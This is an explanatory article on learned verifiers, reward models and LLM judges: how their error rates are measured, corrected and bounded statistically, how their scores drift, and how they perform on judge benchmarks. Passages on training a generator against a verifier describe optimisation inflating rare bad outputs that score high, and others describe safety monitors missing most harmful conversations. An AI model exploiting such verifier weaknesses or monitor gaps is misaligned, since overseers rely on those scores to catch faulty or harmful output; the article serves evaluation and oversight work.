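# Learned verifiers that check other models' outputs, and how to tell when their scores stop tracking quality

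## What a learned verifier does and what it means for its score to track quality

A learned verifier is a model trained to score the output of another model, called the generator. The output might be a proof, a program patch, a contract summary or a reply to a customer. The verifier reads it, usually together with the task, and returns a number or a pass/fail verdict. Developers use these results to hold back faulty outputs, choose among several attempts at a task, monitor a system in service and train the generator. Papers on training often call the verifier a reward model and the generator a policy.

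A verifier's score is useful only to the extent that it tracks quality. To find out whether it does, someone has to compare the verifier's verdicts with reference labels, which are trusted verdicts on the same outputs from a human expert or an exact check. Those labels are scarce, which is usually why people built the verifier. Most outputs therefore have a score but no reference label, and trust in the score rests on comparisons made on other outputs, often some time ago.

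### Exact checks, learned verifiers and human review

Some outputs can be checked exactly. Unit tests can check a program, and a proof checker, software that goes through a formal proof line by line, can check a proof. Such checks take little compute per output and give the same result every time, but they are possible only when someone can write down the criterion beforehand. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used them for only some of its tasks: plain string matching for one family of short-answer questions, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions for maths problems, and test cases for programming problems. For five other question sets, covering trivia, common sense, science and medicine, it relied instead on a small language model that saw the question, the correct answer and the generator's answer and replied yes or no.

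Exact checks also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested widely used rule-based programs for grading mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones, usually because they failed to recognize equivalent forms such as "180 minutes" and "3 hours". They rejected a larger share of correct answers as the generators became stronger. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a different problem with proof checkers. A proof checker certifies that each step follows, but if a language model also wrote the formal statement of the theorem, nothing certifies that the statement matches the intended theorem.

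Human review is at the other end. A person can judge almost any output against the purpose of the task, but this takes time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work such as spreadsheets and reports, experts in the relevant occupation took over an hour on average for each comparison of deliverables, and they agreed with each other 71% of the time. The contractors who ranked model replies for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed at about the same rate, 73%, so competent people often disagree even about the reference label. The supply of reviewers also doesn't grow just because there is more to review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a fleet of coding agents can multiply the number of patches without adding any human time to review them, and that reviewers start checking less carefully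 when the harm from a missed defect feels remote.

A learned verifier needs only one model call per output, which costs far less than an hour of an expert's time, and it works on any task for which someone can supply examples or instructions. But its verdicts come with no guarantee. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found the same trade-off throughout: the cheaper, earlier and more frequent the verdict, the less one can conclude about the task from a high score. *GDPval* trained and released a grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another, and did not consider it a full substitute for them.

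Operators often run the tiers in sequence. In one design that Huang and colleagues tested, the rules go first and a learned verifier checks only the answers they reject, which recovers correct answers written in an unusual form. Cases that the middle tier cannot settle then go to a human, and the operator's thresholds determine how many there are. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that looks for audit risks in company filings. It scores documents rather than another model's outputs, but the routing works the same way. The system settled 258 of 310 test filings and sent the other 52 (16.8%) to manual review. Five of the filings it settled (1.94%) were wrong, and under this routing no auditor would review them.

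When reviewers are short of time, the order in which they check cases also matters. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which addresses errors in two datasets of English sentences paired with logical formulas, sorts cases by a language model's verdict. Cases with unparseable output come first, because that output doesn't show whether a correction is needed. Cases marked unsure also rank high, because accuracy is lowest there. Reviewers check confident "yes" verdicts last, and only if they have time. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means reviewers are least likely to check the bad outputs that the verifier wrongly approved.

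### How a verifier arrives at a number

A reward model trained on preferences learns from pairs. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training adjusts the model until preferred responses get the higher scores. The standard formula, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

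P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred response, and a lead of two points to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. A raw score of 3.2 therefore has no fixed meaning, and training does not force it to mean the same thing on different prompts.

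A classifier learns from labels on individual outputs. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) established this approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions from a generator for each training problem, labelled each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second language model to output the probability that a solution is correct. These labels are easy to produce, but a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning counts as correct, and the verifier is trained to predict that label. A classifier can also use the generator's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes, instead of the text. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained small decision-tree models on these activations to estimate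 the probability that the answer is correct.

A verifier can catch flawed reasoning by scoring each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of 75,000 mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, which gave about 800,000 labels. Their verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Longer solutions therefore score lower even when their steps are rated just as highly. If every step gets 0.98, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a thirty-step solution scores 0.55.

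In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a generative verifier, a language model that answers the question "Is the answer correct?", and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. In the stronger version, the model first writes out a check of the solution, and the score is the average over 32 such checks. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution missed the word "each" and charged $8 for the pair instead of $16. An ordinary classifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price in its written check, found the mismatch, and gave a score of 0.0015. On another wrong solution, which had an algebra mistake, the classifier gave 0.827 and the generative verifier gave 0.438, correctly below one half, but not by much.

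An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade outputs, without special training. It is the quickest kind of learned verifier to set up. The prompt describes the task and the criteria and asks for a verdict or a mark, say from 1 to 20. Whole-number marks are coarse. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a standard judge gave both candidates the same mark in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer's command line. Their remedy is to average all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it prints one. If a judge puts 90% on a 7 and 10% on an 8 for one output, and 55% on a 7 and 45% on an 8 for another, it prints a 7 for both, but the averages are 7.1 and 7.45. With this method and 20 score levels, the judge ranked the successful attempt above the failed one in 77.5%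 of pairs, compared with 73.1% with a single level.

### Uses of a score, and the errors that matter for each

Gating means deciding separately for each output whether to release it or hold it back, which requires a well-chosen threshold. At a given threshold, a verifier has a false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad outputs it passes, and a false rejection rate, which is the share of good outputs it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

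An operator can't tell from a verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates alone how far to trust a particular verdict. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, a verifier with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10% would accept 20 bad outputs and reject 90 good ones. More than half of its 170 rejections would then be wrong, compared with about 2% of its 830 acceptances.

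| | Verifier flags | Verifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The verifier flags 170 outputs, but only 80 of them (47%) are bad, even though it correctly passes nine in ten good outputs. It passes 830, of which 20 (2.4%) are bad. If people then review only the flagged outputs, they check 170 instead of 1,000 and can catch at most 80 of the 100 bad ones. Accuracy is a poor summary of these results, because the verifier is right on 890 outputs and a rule that passed everything would be right on 900.

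With the same two rates, the share of flagged outputs that are actually bad depends heavily on how many bad outputs there are to begin with. If 20 of the thousand outputs are bad instead of 100, the verifier flags 114, of which only 16 (14%) are bad. If 500 are bad, it flags 450, of which 400 (89%) are bad. This matters when reading published figures, because many test sets contain equal numbers of good and bad cases. For instance, *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports rates of 2.0% for both errors on 200 human-judged cases, half meant to be valid and half invalid. On such a set, about 98% of rejections are correct. At the same error rates, that figure falls to 84% for the thousand outputs above with 100 bad.

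The operator also has to choose a threshold, and nothing makes 0.5 the natural choice. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen had to turn the scores of many verifiers into comparable pass/fail votes before combining them, and chose the thresholds with the help of labels on 1% of the data. The choice is easier when a score is calibrated, which means that, read as a probability, it matches how often outputs with that score are good. Of the outputs that score 0.8, for example, 80% should be good. An operator who can accept one bad output in twenty could then release everything above 0.95. But calibration also depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If such a classifier is otherwise well fitted, a score of 0.5 means that the evidence in the solution points neither way. In a stream where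 nine outputs in ten are good, outputs with that score would therefore be good about nine times in ten.

Ranking outputs doesn't require a threshold. In best-of-N selection, a system draws N outputs for one task and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest, so doubling every score wouldn't change the result. The usual measure of how well a verifier orders outputs is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random good output above a random bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ordering. Piotrowski and colleagues note that the AUC bears directly on best-of-N selection, while a rule that accepts an answer or tries again also needs a threshold, which someone has to tune separately. A verifier can be well calibrated without ordering outputs well, and vice versa. For example, if 90% of outputs are good and the verifier gives every output a score of 0.9, it is perfectly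 calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC computed over a mixture of tasks can also make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose the verifier only gives high scores on easy tasks and low scores on hard ones. Good outputs will mostly outscore bad ones because most good outputs come from easy tasks, but the verifier cannot pick out the one that works among ten attempts at a hard task. Best-of-N selection requires the verifier to rank outputs correctly within each task.

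Teams also track the average score, or the share of outputs flagged, from week to week. A verifier that misjudges many individual outputs can still be useful for this, as long as its error rates stay constant. In the worked example, the verifier flags 17% of outputs. If the generator gets worse and bad outputs rise from 10% to 20%, the flagged share rises to 24%. The flagged share also rises to 24% if the generator stays the same but the verifier's false rejection rate rises from 10% to about 18%. One way to check whether the verifier's error rates have changed is to have the current verifier regularly rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with frozen human labels.

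Training the generator on the score is the most demanding use of a verifier. After each batch of outputs, the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including bad ones that score high. These may be so rare among ordinary outputs that they barely affect the false acceptance rate, but training makes them more common. The verifier therefore needs resistance to optimisation, meaning that its score still tracks quality on outputs produced by pushing the score up. An AUC or false acceptance rate measured on outputs made before training cannot establish this, because they may include few or none of the outputs that training will lead to.

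### Four ways a score loses touch with quality

Each of these measures describes how a verifier performs on a particular set of outputs at a particular time. Verifier drift is a change over time in how well the scores match quality, whether the verifier or the outputs it scores have changed.

Scores can also change because the verifier itself has changed. For example, a software firm might grade its help-desk bot with a judge model rented from a provider. If the provider installs a new version over the weekend, replies on Monday could get lower marks than identical replies got on Friday.

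A verifier's scores can also stop tracking quality when the outputs are of a new kind. For example, a bank might train a verifier on its letters to customers about mortgages, then start writing to them about car loans. The verifier will still score the new letters, even though its training included no letters about car loans.

Selecting outputs by a verifier's score, or training a model to raise that score, can make the score stop tracking quality even when the verifier and the tasks stay the same. For example, suppose an online shop generates fifty descriptions of a kettle and publishes the one with the highest score. If the verifier overrates confident claims even slightly, the published description is likely to promise something the kettle does not do, even though most of the fifty were accurate.

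Finally, the standard of quality can change while the verifier and the outputs stay the same. For example, if a tax authority raises an allowance in April, a verifier of tax advice can keep passing answers that use the old figure, which was correct until then.

These causes also occur together. If a firm retrains its generator on the score in the same month that its provider updates the judge, the firm can't tell from the average score alone how much each change contributed to the shift.

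## What statistics can guarantee about a verifier's scores

Statistical methods can use an imperfect verifier's verdicts to produce a sound estimate of overall quality, or to set a threshold with a known error rate. All of them need reference labels and assume that new outputs resemble the labelled ones in some way. The kind of resemblance and the number of labels required depend on the method.

### Correcting a pass rate

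A verifier's raw pass rate is usually a wrong estimate of the share of good outputs, even when its error rates never change. Good outputs pass unless the verifier falsely rejects them, and bad outputs pass when it falsely accepts them. If g is the true share of good outputs, then

pass rate = g × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − g) × false acceptance rate.

Solving for g gives the correction:

g = (pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate).

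In the example of 1,000 outputs with 100 bad ones, the verifier passed 83%, with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%. The correction gives (0.83 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.90, which is the true share of good outputs.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that the raw pass rate is too high when few outputs are good and too low when most are. With the error rates above, the raw rate is correct only when two thirds of outputs are good. It also understates changes. At the same error rates, a 10-point increase in the share of good outputs raises it by only 7 points.

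Now suppose the false acceptance rate rises to 50% and nobody notices, while the generator stays the same. Of the 100 bad outputs, 50 now pass instead of 20, so the raw pass rate rises to 86%. An operator who still uses the old error rates computes (0.86 − 0.20) / 0.70 and reports that 94% of outputs are good, when the true share is still 90%.

The same algebra can set a limit for an acceptance test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates on a small labelled set and uses them to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags. For the verifier above, a limit of 10% bad outputs becomes a limit of 17% flagged outputs. After the unnoticed rise in false acceptance, a generator with 17.5% bad outputs would meet that limit.

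Comparing two generators is riskier, because a verifier can have different error rates on each. Suppose generator A is good 80% of the time and generator B 79%, but the verifier accepts 20% of A's bad outputs and 30% of B's, because B's mistakes are harder to spot. An operator who corrects both pass rates with the error rates measured on A gets 80% for A and 82% for B, and picks the worse generator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of such reversals in near-ties and advises evaluators to justify applying one set of error rates to several models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an estimator whose stratified version allows the judge's accuracy to vary between kinds of output.

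### What the error rates cost to measure

The false acceptance rate takes the most labelling to measure, because only bad outputs carry information about it. With 100 labelled bad outputs and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. If one output in ten is bad, someone has to label about 1,000 random outputs to find 100 bad ones. Experts took an hour or more over each comparison in *GDPval*, and at that rate the labelling would take one person about half a year of working time. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels.

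Labelling only the outputs the verifier flagged would find bad ones faster, but it would miss every false acceptance, because false acceptances are bad outputs that the verifier passed.

The 8-point margin matters much more for a gate, which could let through anywhere from 12 to 28 of every 100 bad outputs, than for a corrected pass rate, because few outputs are bad. In the example, an 8-point error in the false acceptance rate moves the estimated pass rate by about 1 point, while the same error in the false rejection rate would move it by about 10. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten good and ten bad outputs, and then dividing the remaining labels between the two types to make the final interval as short as possible. In the example, their rule gives roughly three bad outputs for every ten good ones.

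An operator with 1,000 random labels could also ignore the verifier and count the good outputs, which would give 90%, plus or minus 1.9 points. The corrected pass rate would have a margin of 2.8 points, even if the verifier had scored millions more outputs, because the correction relies on uncertain estimates of the verifier's error rates. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than direct counting. By their formula, a verifier that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right about 85% of the time if half the outputs are good, and about 93% of the time if nine in ten are.

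None of the seven LLM judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is therefore most attractive when one set of labels can be used for many later batches, but the estimated error rates can become outdated over that time.

Confidence intervals that contain the true value as often as they should can still be wide. When Lee and colleagues used a tenth of the Chatbot Arena votes to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 points wide on average. They also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points, but in that example the raw pass rate equals the false acceptance rate, so the corrected estimate is zero and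 the interval extends only upward.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the verifier's bias directly, without using the two error rates. The verifier scores every output, and people label a random sample of them. The average label minus the average verdict on that sample estimates the bias, and adding this difference to the verifier's pass rate on all outputs gives the corrected estimate.

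Suppose the verifier passes 83% of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, people approve 178 (89%) and the verifier passes 163 (81.5%), so the verifier's pass rate is 7.5 points too low. Adding 7.5 points to the overall 83% gives an estimated approval rate of 90.5%. The human labels alone would have given 89%, but the verifier's pass rate was lower on the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more bad outputs than usual.

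This estimate is right on average however poor the verifier is, as long as the labelled sample is random. A poor verifier makes it less precise, sometimes less precise than using the labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the variance formulas. With the error rates in the example, the simple version has a variance of 0.105 per label, compared with 0.090 for labels alone. Applying only part of the verifier's adjustment fixes this. The best weight here is about 0.45, which turns the 89% into 89.7% instead of 90.5%. With that weight, 100 labels are as informative as about 145 labels without the verifier.

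The guarantee covers only the outputs that the sample was drawn from. The table shows what happens when an operator stops labelling and keeps using old numbers. Those numbers are either the two error rates or the 7-point bias that the simple version measures when 90% of outputs are good.

| What changes | True share good | Raw pass rate | Corrected with old error rates | Corrected with old bias |
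|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| The generator gets worse | 80% | 76% | 80% | 83% |
| False acceptance rises to 50% | 90% | 86% | 94% | 93% |

The correction based on error rates still works when the share of good outputs changes, but an old bias estimate does not. Lee and colleagues found this in simulations that held the true share of good outputs at 50% and varied the share in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Their correction stayed accurate, but prediction-powered inference did not. They assume that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs are the same in both sets, which they consider realistic when the judge and its prompt stay the same. This assumption can still fail, because a generator that starts making subtler mistakes raises the false acceptance rate even if nobody changes the verifier.

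### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues proved that a verifier can reduce the number of true labels needed to evaluate a model by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the true labels. This limit applies even to the best possible method, however many extra outputs the verifier scores. If the verifier is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, ρ² is at most one half, so the verifier can at best halve the number of labels needed.

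The proof applies when labels and verdicts are pass/fail, the labeled outputs are a uniformly random sample, and the estimator is right on average. It also requires the judge to agree with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The verifier in the running example meets this condition, since it is right on 890 outputs and the generator on 900. Its factor of about 1.45 is well below the ceiling.

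The measured savings were usually smaller than the theory allows. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chat replies, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

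A high agreement rate does not remove the limit, since a judge that passes nearly everything can reach one when most outputs are good. Agreement of 90% also allows a bias of up to 10 points in either direction, so without further assumptions a ranking of two models is reliable only when they differ by more than 20 points. The bias can even favour weaker models. When a judge supplies the answer key, a better model loses marks on the questions it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU questions right, as the key, and the ranking of the ten best models was badly scrambled.

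The ceiling rises when judging is easier than doing the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised verifier. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the ceiling doubles to a factor of four. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each rarely more than doubled the value of a label in tests with strong models. The ceiling depends on how the judge compares with the generator, so a stronger judge does not raise it if the generators improve just as fast.

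### Thresholds with guarantees

Conformal risk control helps an operator decide which outputs to release, which an estimate of average quality can't do. It uses labelled examples to choose a score threshold that keeps a chosen error rate within a limit. To accept no more than 20% of bad outputs, an operator with 100 labelled bad outputs counts how many would pass at each threshold, adds one in case the next bad output also passes, and divides by 101. The operator then uses the lowest threshold where the result is no more than 20%, which lets through at most 19 of the 100.

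The added one also sets a minimum number of labels. With nine bad outputs, the result is one tenth even if none passes, so no limit below 10% is possible. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 bad outputs, which means labeling about 1,000 randomly chosen outputs when one in ten is bad.

The 20% limit holds only on average over the labelled sets the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets more than 20% of bad outputs through. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound so that the limit holds for, say, 90% of possible labelled sets. With an exact binomial bound, at most 14 of the 100 labelled bad outputs may pass, so the gate also rejects more good outputs.

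Both versions assume that the labelled examples and the new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A model update or a new kind of task breaks this assumption, and the threshold then has no guarantee until someone labels new examples. Ordinary calibration gives a weaker assurance even without such a change. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) calibrates a gate that passes work from a small model to a larger one, and notes that good average calibration on a validation set does not bound the gate's chance of misrouting a new case.

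A guarantee on one error rate also doesn't limit the other. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested conformal risk control on outputs that a generator was still writing. In their system, CRC Monitor, a verifier scores the output after every step, and the first score below the threshold triggers an alarm. Most of their tests limited the false alarm rate, which is the false rejection rate for whole outputs. They tested the system on mathematical solutions from a strong and a weak generator and on two sets of harmful conversations and replies, and the false alarm rate stayed under control on all of them.

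The share of bad outputs that the monitor caught varied much more. The paper shows these results only in charts, but *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the work, gives approximate figures. With a 20% limit on false alarms, the monitor caught about 80% of the weak generator's wrong solutions and 75% of the strong one's. It caught nearly all harmful outputs in the FineHarm dataset, for which the verifier was specially trained, but only 32% of the harmful conversations in Anthropic's red-teaming data, where the verifier was the general-purpose Llama Guard. A more complex monitor that uses the whole history of scores caught 54% of those conversations, but raised its alarms about twice as far into the conversation.

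The method can limit missed detections instead. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on the mathematical solutions, and the limit held, but strict limits caused many false alarms. They also tried replacing the verifier with a signal that takes no extra computation: the probability the generator gave to the least likely word or word fragment in each step. With the false alarm limit near 30%, this signal caught about half of the weak generator's wrong solutions, while the verifier caught over 90%.

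A gate that holds back every output would meet any limit on false acceptance, so a guarantee alone does not make a gate useful. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for agents that search for information and use tools, finds the thresholds that meet the limit, then picks a useful one. When a score crosses the chosen threshold, the agent can abstain, search again, switch to a safer tool or pass the case to a human.

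A limit can also hold overall while failing badly for one group. If 80 of 100 bad outputs are of a common type, and the gate passes 10% of those and 60% of the other 20, its overall false acceptance rate is only 20%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which checks the individual fields in an agent's calls to software tools, sets a separate threshold and error limit for each type of field. Each type then needs its own labelled examples, and types that cannot support a guarantee alone share one threshold in a pooled high-risk group.

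### Escalating uncertain cases

Limiting the false acceptance rate does not limit the share of bad outputs among those released. In the running example, that share would rise from 2.4% to 18% if half of all outputs became bad. An operator who cares about what gets released needs a guarantee on the verdicts the system acts on.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a guarantee for judges that compare two responses. A judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. For at least 90% of the calibration sets one might draw, the share of those verdicts that match the human majority is at least a chosen target. To set the threshold, the method starts near full confidence and lowers it step by step on labelled examples, stopping before the upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate exceeds what the target allows.

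The confidence score comes from prompting the judge several times, each time with example choices from a different human annotator, and averaging the probabilities it gives to each answer. This halved GPT-4's calibration error compared with using the judge's own probability, which was much too high.

If a cheap judge isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger one. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, set on the labelled cases that earlier judges left undecided, and the permitted chance of failure is divided equally among the judges. On Chatbot Arena conversations, with 500 labelled examples and a target of 85% agreement with people, three judges decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, made only 17.5% of these decisions. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. A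 GPT-4 threshold chosen to meet the target on the labelled examples, with no allowance for chance, met the target in only 54% of splits.

The guarantee does not cover the other 37% of cases, which someone still has to deal with. These cases also tend to be harder for people. In a follow-up study with a 90% target, human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on cases the judges had left undecided and 90% of the time on those they had decided. Dropping the undecided cases can also bias a comparison of generators, because a judge may abstain more often on one generator's outputs than on another's. Dorner and colleagues raise this objection to Jung and colleagues' approach.

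The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new cases come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues broke this assumption by calibrating on outputs from one set of models and testing on outputs from entirely different ones. The judges still met every target in more than 90% of splits, although at the 85% target they decided only 55% of cases. This is encouraging for operators who change generators, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Both sets of conversations also came from the same platform, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a new kind of task.

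Guarantees for a whole sequence of models are still incomplete. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that two earlier methods, which control when a query goes to another model, do not measure how much each stage adds to the errors the system accepts across all queries. With either method, an operator who sees the overall error rate rise would not know which stage needs a new threshold.

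## How verifiers do against answers already known

A verifier benchmark is a collection of outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. Researchers run a verifier over the collection and count how often it is right. They can also change the generator, the verifier or the type of task, and see which changes make the verdicts less reliable.

### Benchmarks and current scores

Each item in JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues released in 2024, is a question with a correct answer and an incorrect one. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same model wrote both answers, so differences in style give the judge little help. The commonly used version has 350 pairs written by GPT-4o. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none.

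*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a verifier pick the one correct answer out of four for most of its 1,865 prompts, so a guess succeeds 25% of the time instead of the 50% it would with two answers. A smaller set of prompts has several correct answers. For "Name a colour of the rainbow", for example, a verifier should score "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer.

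Some labels in this benchmark are more trustworthy than others. Programs check whether an answer follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, and people checked every mathematics item. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on a label, and people only spot-checked the results. This part of the benchmark therefore can't reveal a mistake that the labelling models and the tested verifier all make.

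In 2025, the best average score on RewardBench 2 was 84.1%, from a specially trained reward model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. The hardest category was precise instructions, where the leading model scored 66.3%.

Scores for picking one answer out of four are not comparable with scores on pairs. A judge that prefers the correct answer in 90% of pairs might pick it out of four 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts.

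Small trained judges still score poorly on JudgeBench. *VERA* (2026), a method for periodically updating a judge (not the audit model VERA-8B), reached 57% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 62% with a 14-billion-parameter one. With only 350 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points either way.

Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder or to cover other kinds of judging. JudgeBench-Pro, a successor to JudgeBench, has 1,178 pairs with misleading features added to exploit judges' biases. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that work as agents and sets up each task's software environment before the judge begins.

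*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each question and a second answer with one planted error. The error was a made-up fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Of the seven judges tested, all from 2024 and 2025, most scored above 90% on most measures. To separate them, Li and colleagues looked at the 245 items that at least one judge got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall on these, at 89.7%, against 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the error was a missing qualification, Sonnet scored lower than Haiku, at 59.2% against 70.5%.

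Choosing items by the judges' own mistakes could distort this comparison, so Li and colleagues also used 139 hard items they had built without looking at those mistakes. The two judges best at noticing missing qualifications were among the bottom three overall. The sample is small for four types of error, but it suggests that a firm checking contract summaries, where omissions matter a lot, could pick the wrong judge if it relied on overall accuracy.

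### When a second model's check helps

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as both generators and verifiers. Most of the analysis covers 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The nine tasks were Sudoku, matrix multiplication, logic puzzles, two sets of mathematics problems and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then marked the answer correct or incorrect.

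Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how much a system would improve by drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. In the running example, 90% of all outputs are good and 97.6% of accepted ones are, so the gain is 7.6 percentage points.

A more accurate verifier can have a smaller gain. Suppose another verifier rejects 2% of the good outputs but accepts 60% of the bad ones. It is right on 922 of the 1,000 outputs, compared with 890 for the original verifier. But its gain is 3.6 points, which is smaller because it accepts three times as many bad outputs.

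The estimate also assumes that another attempt might succeed. If all 100 bad outputs came from questions the generator can never answer correctly, trying again would not help. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 pairs of generators and verifiers, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with higher predicted gains tended to improve more, and predicted and actual gains matched more closely with ten attempts than with three.

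Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checks by other models in the same family, and most from checks by other families. The newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-checking, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

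The strength of the generators also explains part of this difference. A generator that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from any verifier. This limit always applies when a strong model checks its own answers, but many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker models with more room to improve. The averages therefore don't show how much a strong generator would gain if its operator replaced self-checking with a verifier from another family.

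The study also counted some pairs of related models as cross-family, because its DeepSeek models were Qwen models trained further on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. If shared ancestry makes checking less useful, the study understates the benefit of using an unrelated verifier.

Gains were also larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on recalling facts. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers, which is much easier than solving it. Checking a fact about chemistry usually requires knowing the fact, so a verifier with the same gap in its knowledge as the generator can't help.

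### Harder problems and stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined problem difficulty, generator strength and verifier ability separately. The study used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the study measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all models.

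As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more correct answers, but their false acceptance rate showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct answer because it differs from their own wrong one. Two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict also caught more wrong answers when problems were easier.

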